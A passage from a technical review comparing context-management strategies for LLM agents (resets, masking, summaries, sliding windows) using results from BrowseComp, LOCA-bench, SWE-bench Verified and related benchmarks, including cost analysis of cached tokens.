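These are large gains for a method that takes a few lines of code and no training. With resets, the 30-billion-parameter REDSearcher scored higher on BrowseComp than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 did without them.

### How forgetting can help

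Part of the explanation is that the agent gets more time to search. An agent that reaches the limit without an answer scores nothing, but after a reset it can continue. DeepSeek's researchers present the strategies mainly as a way to use more computation on each question.

A reset also lets the agent abandon a bad start. *QuarkMedSearch* observes that the context often overflows because the model chose a poor search plan early on and kept adding unproductive tool calls. The model tends to continue a plan that stays in the prompt, so removing the plan may lead it to try something else.

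Discard-all therefore works much like a series of fresh attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real attempts are not fully independent, because the same model starts from the same question each time. The agent must also recognize the right answer when it finds it. BrowseComp questions make this easier because they list several conditions that the agent can check.

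The most detailed evidence comes from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined how runs ended in four open models. The models often gave up, or submitted a wrong answer they were openly unsure of, long before the context window was full. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, 53.4% of the runs by Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has a 256,000-token window, ended in one of these two ways, and none ended because the window filled up. The models also gave up on questions that they answered correctly in most of their other attempts.

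To find out why, Xia and colleagues had another model label each step according to whether the agent was struggling, meaning that it was failing repeatedly or making no progress. Runs with a larger share of struggling steps generally ended without a conclusive answer more often than other runs of similar length, and longer runs did so more often than shorter ones with a similar share. This is a correlation, and harder questions produce both more struggling and more inconclusive endings. But a second test suggests that the record of earlier steps contributes. When the researchers told Qwen3.5 to continue searching after an inconclusive ending, up to twice per run, the rate of such endings fell only from 53.4% to 53.0%. It fell much further when they deleted the old tool results.

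Their version of discard-all removes slightly less than DeepSeek's, since it keeps the last tool response. They set the trigger at three context lengths and limited each run to 100 turns. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other outcomes.

| Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp | Correct (%) | Tool calls | Gave up, or unsure and wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Confident but wrong (%) |
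|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| Discarding at 64,000 tokens | 41.8 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| Discarding at 48,000 tokens | 43.4 | 35.1 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| Discarding at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

Accuracy rose by almost ten points even though the agent had never come close to filling its window, so the gain can't have come from extra room. The earlier the harness discarded the history, the less often the model gave up and the longer it searched. The drop in how often it gave up is larger than the variation from run to run, but the differences in accuracy between the three thresholds are not. Not all of the extra searching led to a correct answer. At the lowest threshold, 17% of the runs reached the turn limit without an answer, and confident wrong answers rose from 11.6% to 19.0%.

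The method also used nearly twice as many tool calls, so plain ReAct might do as well if given as many. Xia and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent up to eight times per question, threw out the runs that gave up or were unsure, and took a majority vote among the rest. At a similar number of tool calls, the best method of managing the context still won on BrowseComp. The repeated ReAct runs matched or beat it on xbench-DeepSearch, another set of web-search questions, where the models gave up less often.

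### When a fresh start fails

Resets help least when agents rarely give up and when questions need a long chain of evidence. With GLM-4.7, resets raised accuracy on the BrowseComp sample from 33.8% to 46.0%, but on xbench-DeepSearch they barely changed accuracy (56.0% before, 55.4% after) and used 40% more tool calls.

*LoHoSearch* (2026) introduces a benchmark with a larger search space and more complicated questions than BrowseComp. Combining discard-all with a check that the answer met every condition in the question raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14 points on BrowseComp, but by only 6.8 points, to 16.8%, on the new benchmark. The paper attributes the difference to the longer chains of reasoning that its questions require. An agent that loses everything at each reset has to complete the whole chain before the next reset. In the worked example, it would have fourteen calls to do so,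 however many times it restarted.

A reset can also discard a clue the agent has just found. *AgentSwing* (2026) describes a run in which an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper. By turn 23, its record contained three wrong guesses and one new clue that pointed to the right person. The researchers continued the run from that point in three ways. When they discarded everything, the agent lost the clue and went back to broad searching. When they used a summary, it carried on with one of the wrong guesses. When they kept only the most recent steps, it still had the clue and soon reached the answer. Their system tries these options side by side for a few turns and then continues with the most promising one. In another example, with a different model, it chose to discard everything.

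A compromise that needs less compute is to combine a sliding window with resets. The search agent in *GLM-5* (2026) keeps only its most recent rounds in full. If the context still grows past 32,000 tokens, the harness discards everything and starts again. This combination did better than resets alone at every budget tested, and reached 75.9 on BrowseComp. The sliding window delays the reset, so the agent has more steps to finish a line of inquiry.

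All of these results come from search, where repeating a forgotten step wastes only time and money. Xia and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other long tasks, such as software development. There, a reset clears the record but leaves the agent's half-finished changes in the files, and the agent has no record of why it made them. An agent that sends emails or places orders could repeat those actions, just as LangChain's agent repeated calls, making fifteen instead of four.

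## Errors that appear before the window is full: LOCA-bench

The search agents that Xia and colleagues studied gave up long before their context windows were full, so their failures were visible. Agents that work with databases, email and spreadsheets also fail before the window is full, but they may submit incomplete or incorrect work as if it were finished.

Research on context rot began with single questions about long texts. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues, known as "lost in the middle", that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt. Du and colleagues found that longer input can lower performance even when the model retrieves everything it needs. In July 2025, the database company Chroma published a report that called the decline context rot and measured it across the models of the time.

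Newer models are often much better at finding things in long texts, but progress has been uneven. In the MRCR v2 test, a model must find a particular passage among several similar ones in a long text. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. The next version, Opus 4.7, was better at software engineering but dropped to 32.2% on this test, as All Things How reports.

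Besides finding a passage, an agent has to decide where to look, when it has looked enough and what to do with the results.

### One task at seven sizes

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested how agents perform as the amount of data around a task grows. They took 15 tasks from Toolathlon, an existing benchmark for agents, and wrote a generator for each that can produce more or less data. In one task, the agent has to list final exams in a spreadsheet. Some exams are announced on Canvas, a website for managing courses, and the rest by email. The generator controls the number of courses, the share of exams announced by email and the amount of irrelevant material. It can also add exceptions, such as courses with no exam. The agent's instructions stay the same whatever the settings.

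The researchers measure an environment's size by running a script that makes the tool calls an agent would need and counting the tokens in all the results. They call this total the environment description length. It differs from the length of the scratchpad, which also contains the agent's thoughts and calls, and contains a result twice if the agent fetches it twice.

LOCA-bench has 15 tasks, each set at seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five versions at each size, which makes 75 tasks per size. The agents work on local imitations of services such as BigQuery, Google Calendar and the online-shop software WooCommerce. At the end, a script compares the resulting files and databases with the correct ones, and the agent gets no credit for a spreadsheet with even one wrong row.

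Zeng and colleagues ran seven models in a plain ReAct harness and let each use its full context window. If the record grew too long for the window, the harness kept only the most recent tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | Window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 400K | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
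| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Filling the context window explains part of the decline. At the 128K size, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, and at 256K they averaged 1.84 million. The harness repeatedly cut off earlier results, which Claude then fetched again.

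But Gemini 3 Flash lost accuracy while using less than 5% of its window. Between the 8K and 64K sizes, its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 36.0% as its average run grew from 20,000 to 46,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 averaged 158,000 tokens at the largest size, well under half of its window, and succeeded on only 21.3% of the tasks. Even Claude had lost almost a third of its accuracy by the 64K size, where its average run of 114,000 tokens still fit in its window.

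### More text or more work?

A bigger environment also gives the agent more work, such as more exams to enter, and so more chances to make an error. Suppose an agent handles each item correctly 99% of the time. It will complete a list of 10 items without an error about 90% of the time, but a list of 100 items only 37% of the time, even if the length of the context has no effect on it. LOCA-bench tasks therefore get harder as the environment grows, although the instructions don't change. The same is true of OOLONG, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from all over a long text.

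In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) argues that the number of steps matters, not the length of the context. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability of about r to the power H. Mittal gave nine models simple chores, such as keeping track of account balances through up to 32 operations. The models received the operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all at once in a single prompt. With each doubling of the number of operations, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with the single prompt. The decline was steepest with the shortened history, which should have helped if long contexts were to blame.

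This is good evidence that agents can fail on long chains of steps even with little text in the context. It is weaker evidence that length is harmless, because a record of 32 short operations is much shorter than a LOCA-bench run, and most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Shortening the history may also have removed something the models needed.

A cleaner test keeps the work the same and adds only history. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes such a test on web agents. They succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10% of the time when the same task came inside a longer interaction history, although the relevant information was still in the window. They failed mostly by losing track of the goal and getting stuck in loops. Length alone evidently hurts performance, so both causes probably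 contribute to the decline on LOCA-bench, though how much each contributes is unknown.

### Stopping early, overlooking and miscopying

From the 96K size upwards, the amount of text available grew much faster than the amount agents read. GPT-5.2 received 99,000 tokens of tool output per run at the 96K size and only 125,000 at the 256K size. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 read less at 256K than at 128K. Models that read more tended to be more accurate, although an agent doesn't always have to read everything. For example, a database query can return a total without the underlying rows.

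Zeng and colleagues show a run in which the agent failed because it read too little. Its task was to find every product in an online shop that met certain criteria and save the list to a file. It fetched the first 100 products, found that none qualified, concluded that the shop had no qualifying products, and finished without writing anything to the file. The shop had more than 200 products, and the agent could have fetched more by requesting the next page.

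The researchers think the long result made the agent believe it had seen the whole catalogue. That is possible, but the trace shows only that the agent stopped. It may never request a second page, however long the first one is. Such an agent would still pass when the catalogue fits on one page, as it may well do at the smallest sizes, and would fail only in larger shops.

In the exam task, the agent collected the exams from the Canvas announcements and ignored those in the emails. It also never opened the Canvas dashboard, where it could have looked up each exam's course. The spreadsheet was therefore incomplete. The missing exams had never entered the scratchpad, so no method of preserving old steps could have recovered them.

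The third example is a copying error. The agent had to report abnormal sensor readings from a factory. Its database query correctly returned a vibration of 1.61 for machine M006, within the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0. The agent then wrote a Python program to pick out the abnormal readings, but when it copied the data into the code, it entered 2.46 instead of 1.61. The program filtered the readings correctly, but the wrong number made it flag a healthy machine.

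Another agent calculated conversion rates for a test of two web pages. Its instructions were to follow the format of an existing file and keep its column names. It wrote "A_conversion_pct" where the file had "A_conversion %", and failed even though the figures in the printed rows were right. Zeng and colleagues write that the agent did not inspect the existing file. But their printed trace shows it opening the file near the start, so it more likely lost track of the names later.

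The researchers report that such failures are rare in short contexts, but they print only one example of each and give no counts. The examples differ from what Xia and colleagues found in web search, where confident wrong answers were more common in shorter runs, and giving up or submitting an uncertain answer became the usual failure as runs grew longer. A harness can look for an admission of failure and restart the agent, but it is harder for it to detect an incomplete result, such as a tidy spreadsheet that lacks half the exams.

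### What the strategies changed

Zeng and colleagues then added six strategies to the ReAct harness, one at a time, at the 128K size. Three shorten the record once it passes a threshold, by deleting half of the accumulated tool calls and results, deleting all but the latest reasoning, or having the model summarize the history. Of the other three, one reports the remaining space to the model after each tool call, another gives it files for notes, and the last lets it call tools from a program it writes, with only the program's final output entering the context.

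| Accuracy at 128K (%) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete old tool calls and results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Summarize the history | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Report the space left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Files for notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Call tools from a program | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

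With 75 tasks, each task is worth 1.3 points. Eight of the nine results for shortening the record are within two tasks of plain ReAct, a difference that could easily be chance. These results don't show that shortening is ineffective, because many runs must have ended before the harness deleted anything. The threshold was 200,000 tokens for Gemini and GPT-5.2, whose plain runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens.

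Each of these models completed between seven and ten more tasks when it called tools from a program. The runs were also shorter, with DeepSeek's falling from 191,000 tokens to 103,000. The method also addresses two of the printed failures. In one run, the agent wrote a loop that requested pages of products until a page had fewer than 100, so the program checked the whole catalogue. When a program passes a reading from one tool to another, the model doesn't have to retype it.

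Telling the model how much context space remained and giving it files for notes helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 but not DeepSeek, so a model apparently needs some skill to benefit from these aids. The details of the harness also matter. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of programmatic tool calling and to 49.3% with Anthropic's version, but fell to 26.7% in Anthropic's ready-made agent harness. There it started many sub-agents (separate model runs that each handle part of a task) without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself in a context full of useless material, and it invented some of the quiz and assignment details.

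Later experiments also found large differences between harnesses. In *Folio*, Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in five harnesses on 75 LOCA-bench tasks. The model solved between 49 and 66 of them, depending on the harness. They chained the tasks into sessions of 15, so these figures are not comparable with the original table. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) reports 32.0% at the 256K size for a harness that has the model manage its own context, compared with 12.0% for ReAct.

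### Runs that did fill the window

*VibeSearchBench* (2026), by Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and UniPat AI, seems to show how much worse things get once the window is full. In this benchmark, a simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals more of what they want as the conversation goes on. The agent searches the web and then produces a list of facts, which a judge model compares with a reference list of about 300. The score, F1, combines the share of the reference facts that the agent found with the share of its own facts that were relevant.

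In the ReAct version, a model whose context was about to exceed 256,000 tokens had to summarize it and continue from the summary. The table compares runs with at least one such summary to runs with none. It omits Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed2.0 Pro, which almost never filled the window.

| Model | Runs with compression (%) | F1 with compression | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 17.5 | 25.9 |
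| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.0 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0 | 15.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.8 | 15.1 | 27.3 |

The compressed runs scored 8 to 12 points lower. For GPT-5.4 on the professional half of the tasks, F1 fell from 24.8 with no compression to 18.5 with one compression and 11.7 with two or more. The paper concludes that compression directly destroys information the agent had found.

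The comparison can't establish this, because nobody assigned runs to be compressed. Runs are compressed when they get long, which happens when the task is hard or the search is going badly. Even if compression had no effect, the compressed runs could score about ten points lower. This would happen if half the tasks were easy and scored 25, half were hard and scored 12, and 10% of the easy runs and 90% of the hard runs filled the window. The compressed runs would then average 13.3 and the others 23.7.

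The breakdown for GPT-5.4 has the same problem. It covers 98 runs on 100 tasks, about one run per task, so the groups with zero, one and two compressions contain mostly different tasks. The paper notes that harder tasks need more rounds of conversation because the information is more scattered. The pattern also doesn't hold across models. Claude filled its window in 62% of runs and had the best average score, while Gemini never filled its window and scored lower.

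A fair test would continue the same run with and without compression, or at least compare runs on the same task. Xia and colleagues did the second for web search. When they had Qwen3.5 summarize its context at 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on the same 100 BrowseComp questions rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. BrowseComp asks for one short answer, though, so compression may still do harm in VibeSearchBench, where the agent needs hundreds of facts at the end and a summary can easily lose some. But the result does show that comparing long runs with short ones isn't enough to tell whether compression helps or hurts.

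The uncompressed runs also scored poorly, at 25 to 28 points out of 100. Most errors on this benchmark occurred without the window ever filling up.

### Larger windows and better models

There is good evidence that larger windows and better training will remove these failures, which come from last year's models. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 5.3% of LOCA-bench tasks at the 256K size. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its successor, MiniMax M3, solved 49.3%, and MiniMax states that it used the benchmark's official ReAct mode. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the window and how much from the training, because M3's window is a million tokens and M2.1's was 200,000. M3 also has a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to the others.

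Lin and colleagues themselves got much better results with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which solved 89.3% of the tasks at 128K and 86.7% at 256K. Their harness, Scroll, keeps tool results in a Python session outside the window, and the model sees only what its programs print, so the small decline doesn't show that the model can cope with a long context. Both the model and the harness contributed to the result, and the comparison with M3 can't separate their effects.

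When the whole text has to go into the window, accuracy can still fall as the text gets longer. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of connections between points and asks the model to trace them. In results that Agentpedia reports from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when following connections outwards from a starting point, and Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. When the task was only to find the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 even at a million tokens. The best models may be close to solving simple lookups, but not chains of lookups.

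Better general training doesn't guarantee progress either, since Opus 4.7's score dropped on MRCR v2. A larger window alone cannot make an agent open the emails or request the second page of products. M3 failed half of the LOCA-bench tasks even though its window is about four times the size of the largest environment.

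## Hiding old tool outputs or summarizing them: the JetBrains comparison on coding agents

Coding agents fill their context windows mostly with tool output. They read whole source files, list folders and run test suites whose logs can be thousands of lines long. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of SWE-agent, an open-source agent that fixes bugs.

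A harness that deletes whole steps to save space also deletes the agent's thoughts and actions, which take up little room and often record what the agent learned. It could instead hide only the old observations or have a model summarize the old steps. Lindenbauer's team at the software company JetBrains and the Technical University of Munich wanted to know whether the summaries were worth the extra trouble.

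### What each method keeps

The simpler method is called observation masking. Write step i as (r(i), a(i), o(i)), for its reasoning, action and observation. Before step t, the harness keeps the M most recent observations and replaces the older ones:

o′(i) = o(i) if i ≥ t − M

o′(i) = p(i) if i < t − M

Here p(i) is a short placeholder, such as a note that eight lines were omitted. Masking keeps the task and all the thoughts and actions in the prompt. SWE-agent already offered masking, while OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, and Cursor, a commercial one, used summaries.

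In the rolling summary that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the harness waits until N + M steps have accumulated since the last summary. A model then reads the last summary and the N oldest of those steps, and writes a new summary s. The next prompt is

(system prompt, task, s, step t − M, …, step t − 1).

Each new summary incorporates the previous one, so the prompt never holds more than one summary. The researchers set M to 10 for both methods and N to 21, so the first summary comes after 31 steps. In earlier trials on 150 tasks, masking worked better with 10 recent observations than with 20.

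Consider again the worked example used for trimming, in which the fixed part of the prompt takes 4,000 tokens, each thought and action 300, and each observation 1,700. The input limit of 30,000 tokens left room for thirteen steps. With 15-token placeholders and M = 10, a prompt containing k past steps, where k is at least 10, takes

4,000 + 300k + 1,700 × 10 + 15(k − 10) = 20,850 + 315k tokens.

The prompt fits until k reaches 29. Each step after the tenth still adds 315 tokens, down from 2,000. Even if the harness hid every observation, the thoughts, actions and placeholders would fill the space after 82 steps.

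A rolling summary limits the prompt's length, provided the summary itself doesn't keep growing. Thirty-one full steps would not fit in this small window, so suppose N is 8, M is 5 and a summary takes 1,000 tokens. The prompt would grow from 15,000 tokens to 29,000, fall back to 15,000 at the next summary, and repeat this cycle for as long as the agent worked.

In *ReFold*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 50 tasks and a budget of only 16,000 tokens. The agent solved 4 tasks when the harness kept everything. With masking, it solved 17 in the first run, going over the budget on 26 tasks, and 25 in a repeat run. With summaries, it solved 35 and never went over. Masking cut tool output to about a quarter of the agent's peak memory use, but the agent's own thoughts and commands kept accumulating. Current models have far larger windows, so an agent would need a much longer run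 to encounter the same problem.

### Five model configurations on 500 bugs

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran their main comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the project's code and the report or request, and solves the task if its changes pass hidden tests. The researchers used SWE-agent with three models, testing two of them with and without thinking, and allowed up to 250 steps per task. The context windows ranged from 122,000 to one million tokens. In the table, "raw" is the agent that keeps everything.

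| Model | Solved, raw (%) | Masked | Summarized | Cost per task, raw | Masked | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

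Both methods cut costs by 41% to 57% in four of the five configurations. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking, where half of the runs ended within about 15 steps, soon after masking began and long before the first summary.

In the first four rows, neither method changed the solve rate by more than chance could explain. The uncertainty on each difference is three or four points either way, so the methods could still lower the solve rate. But these results give no reason to pay for a summary when a placeholder does as well.

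The last row is much less favourable to both methods. Gemini with thinking solved 40.4% of the tasks with its full record, 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries. The loss from summaries is far too large to be chance. The loss from masking is only just significant (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence in a study that makes ten such comparisons. Thinking raised the raw agent's score by almost eight points, but with summaries the thinking version did worse than the ordinary one. The researchers don't explain this. Their overall conclusion, that both methods halve costs without significantly reducing performance, doesn't hold for this model.

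### Why summaries can lengthen a run

A summary costs money because a model has to write it, and the summarizing agents also tended to take more steps. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 steps with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full record. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 13% longer with summaries than with masking.

JetBrains Research's *Cutting Through the Noise*, the company's own account of the study, suggests that summaries obscure the signs that an agent should give up. This is plausible because a raw record might show the same test failing six times, whereas the summary prompt specifies lists of completed and pending work, which could easily make the project seem to be going well.

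The evidence for this explanation is mixed. With Qwen3-32B, it was masking that lengthened the runs, by 13%. Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried a summary prompt with questions about whether the agent was stuck or going in circles, and what it had not yet tried. This should have shortened the runs if hidden signs of failure were the whole problem, but the runs got even longer and the agent solved no more tasks. The researchers think the criticism gave the agent more ideas to pursue.

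The calls that write the summaries account for up to 7.2% of the cost of a task. With Qwen3-Coder, they cost 4.4 cents per task, more than the 3-cent gap between summarizing and masking. For Gemini with thinking turned off, they cost 1.6 cents of a 6-cent gap, so most of that gap probably comes from the extra steps.

### Masking first, summarizing later

Masking saves tokens from early in a run, but it can't limit the prompt's total length. Summarization can, but it starts late, so Lindenbauer and colleagues combined the two. Their hybrid masks all but the last ten observations from the start and waits much longer to summarize, with N raised from 21 to 43. They chose 43 because that many masked steps are about as long as 21 raw ones, roughly 30,000 tokens. When summarizing, the model reads the original observations rather than the placeholders.

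On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the hybrid cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. Over the full 500 tasks, that would save about $20 compared with masking and $35 compared with summaries. The hybrid also solved 2.6 percentage points more tasks than the raw agent, which on 50 tasks is little more than one extra bug. When the researchers left N at 21, the hybrid raised costs because it generated frequent summaries on top of masking.

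Masking settings don't carry over between harnesses. In a 50-task trial with OpenHands, keeping only the ten latest tool outputs visible (M = 10) did much worse than it had in SWE-agent, and masking matched summaries only when the researchers raised M to 58. SWE-agent deletes attempts that fail because of syntax errors, but OpenHands keeps them in the record. JetBrains Research points out that ten failures in a row would therefore leave an OpenHands agent with only error messages in view. With M = 58, though, the harness hides nothing for the first 58 steps, so shorter runs get no benefit from masking.

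### Newer models and cheap cached tokens

In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with open models newer than the 2025 models in the JetBrains study. They used 201 tasks from the same benchmark and a smaller agent related to SWE-agent. Masking with M = 10 again had little effect on the solve rate, lowering it by 0.5 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B and raising it by 2.0 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder.

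Masking's effect on cost depended on the price of cached tokens, which is at most a tenth of the normal input price on the current price lists that Yang and colleagues cite. At every step, masking changes the prompt ten steps back, so everything after that point loses the caching discount. The table shows the change in cost compared with keeping everything, first with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price and then with no discount.

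| Method | Qwen3.6-27B, tenth / full price | Qwen3-Coder 30B, tenth / full | Qwen3.8-27B, tenth / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking at every step | +116% / −19% | +87% / −25% | +76% / −24% |
| Masking ten results at a time | +5% / −22% | +12% / −4% | −14% / −33% |
| Summaries | +22% / −14% | +28% / +3% | −19% / −53% |

The worked example shows why masking can raise costs when cached tokens are discounted. At the fourteenth call, the raw prompt has 30,000 tokens, of which 2,000 are new. The masked prompt is shorter, at about 24,900 tokens, but the provider has to process about 20,000 of them again. With no discount, masking saves 17% of the input cost of that call. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, the masked call costs as much as 20,500 full-price tokens, compared with 4,800 for the raw call.

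Yang and colleagues give a simple rule for when removing text pays for itself. Let B be the number of tokens removed, S the number of tokens after the change that lose their place in the cache, R the number of calls still to come, and c the price of a cached token as a share of the normal price. Removal saves money if

R · c · B > (1 − c) · S.

In the example, masking one more observation removes 1,685 tokens and makes the provider reprocess 18,000. At c = 0.1, the agent would need 96 more calls to break even. If the window had room for twenty steps and the harness masked the oldest ten observations together, the agent would need about 11.

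The rule assumes that the agent acts the same after the removal as it would have without it, and often it doesn't. With masking at every step, Qwen3.6-27B fetched hidden content again about twice per run and took five more steps. In the full SWE-agent, less frequent masking would have saved 14% to 22% at the tenth price if the agent's actions had stayed the same, but the runs grew by 23 to 28 steps, which wiped out the saving. None of the study's 33 combinations of method, model and harness was cheaper than doing nothing across the whole range of current prices.

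*SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training coding agents, predicted this sort of trouble. It argues that discarding old observations harms coding agents in particular, because they then have to reread files or make up what the code looks like. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) adds that a later edit may need a name or piece of code that didn't look important when it first appeared. The extra fetches support the claim about rereading, but the solve rates don't suggest that agents often fail as a result. Summaries aren't clearly safer. *SWE-Master* proposes them as the remedy, yet they made no measurable difference to its own model. In Yang's tests, Qwen3.8-27B was cheapest with summaries, but its solve rate was 7.8 points lower, a drop close to that of Gemini with thinking.

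The higher costs are harder to reconcile with the halved costs that JetBrains reported. The price list JetBrains used for Qwen3-32B had no discount for cached tokens, which explains part of the difference but not the savings on Gemini, whose costs came from Google's own service. Long runs may matter too, because each removal then reduces the cost of more calls. With GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps, masking at every step cost only 38% more with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price. If the goal is to save money, it makes sense to check the price of cached tokens before turning on masking, and to mask in batches if they are cheap.

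A harness can also let the agent recover hidden text. The one in *ReFold* hides repeated output and steps that the agent has marked as finished, changes the prompt only every third step, and lets the agent bring anything back with a "restore" command. With the full context window, Qwen3.6-27B solved 38 of 50 tasks with or without the harness, but the harness cut the cost by 34%, assuming cached tokens at half the normal price. On 21 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, where cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, it cut the cost by 11%.

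### Search agents and the inverted U

Search agents are a natural second test because observations make up a similarly large share of their records. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that observations took up more than 85% of the tokens in the runs it examined. The harness keeps the five most recent observations and all error messages. It replaces the other observations with placeholders that name the tool and its arguments, and stores the pages so that the agent can open them again.

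The researchers tested models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, mainly on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions. It uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web, so the researchers could also vary the retriever, the program that finds documents matching a query. BM25 is an old method that matches words, AgentIR is a much stronger retriever built for agents, and a third retriever falls in between. The table shows some of the results, ordered by each agent's accuracy without masking.

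| Model and retriever | Accuracy without masking (%) | With masking (%) | Change | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, BM25 | 23.6 | 29.9 | +6.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BM25 | 32.7 | 38.9 | +6.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, BM25 | 45.5 | 48.2 | +2.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, AgentIR | 48.1 | 58.9 | +10.8 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AgentIR | 62.9 | 74.6 | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, AgentIR | 72.5 | 76.2 | +3.7 | 21.4 |
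| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentIR | 79.4 | 79.5 | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentIR | 80.5 | 84.3 | +3.8 | 57.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, AgentIR | 80.7 | 79.6 | −1.1 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gains from masking as an inverted U. With a weak retriever, the agent finds few useful documents, so masking the rest helps little. The gain is largest when a strong retriever finds the evidence but the model has trouble picking it out from everything else. The strongest models can already ignore irrelevant material, and masking sometimes removes something they would have used.

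The pattern is real but approximate. The paper reports a gain of six to seven points with BM25 for every model, but Qwen3.6-35B gained only 2.7. Strong agents also have less room to improve. As a share of the questions each agent got wrong without masking, the net gain was 32% for Qwen3.5-35B and 19% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller difference than the raw points suggest. But GPT-OSS-120B also got a fifth of the questions wrong and gained nothing, so the lack of room only partly explains the pattern.

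The inverted U is harder to see elsewhere. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, masking lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 4.8 points, or five of 103 questions. On the 100 questions of xbench-DeepSearch, masking raised the same model's score by eight points. The five JetBrains configurations don't form an inverted U either. From the weakest raw agent to the strongest, masking changed the solve rate by −2.0, +1.6, +2.8, −4.0 and +1.4 points.

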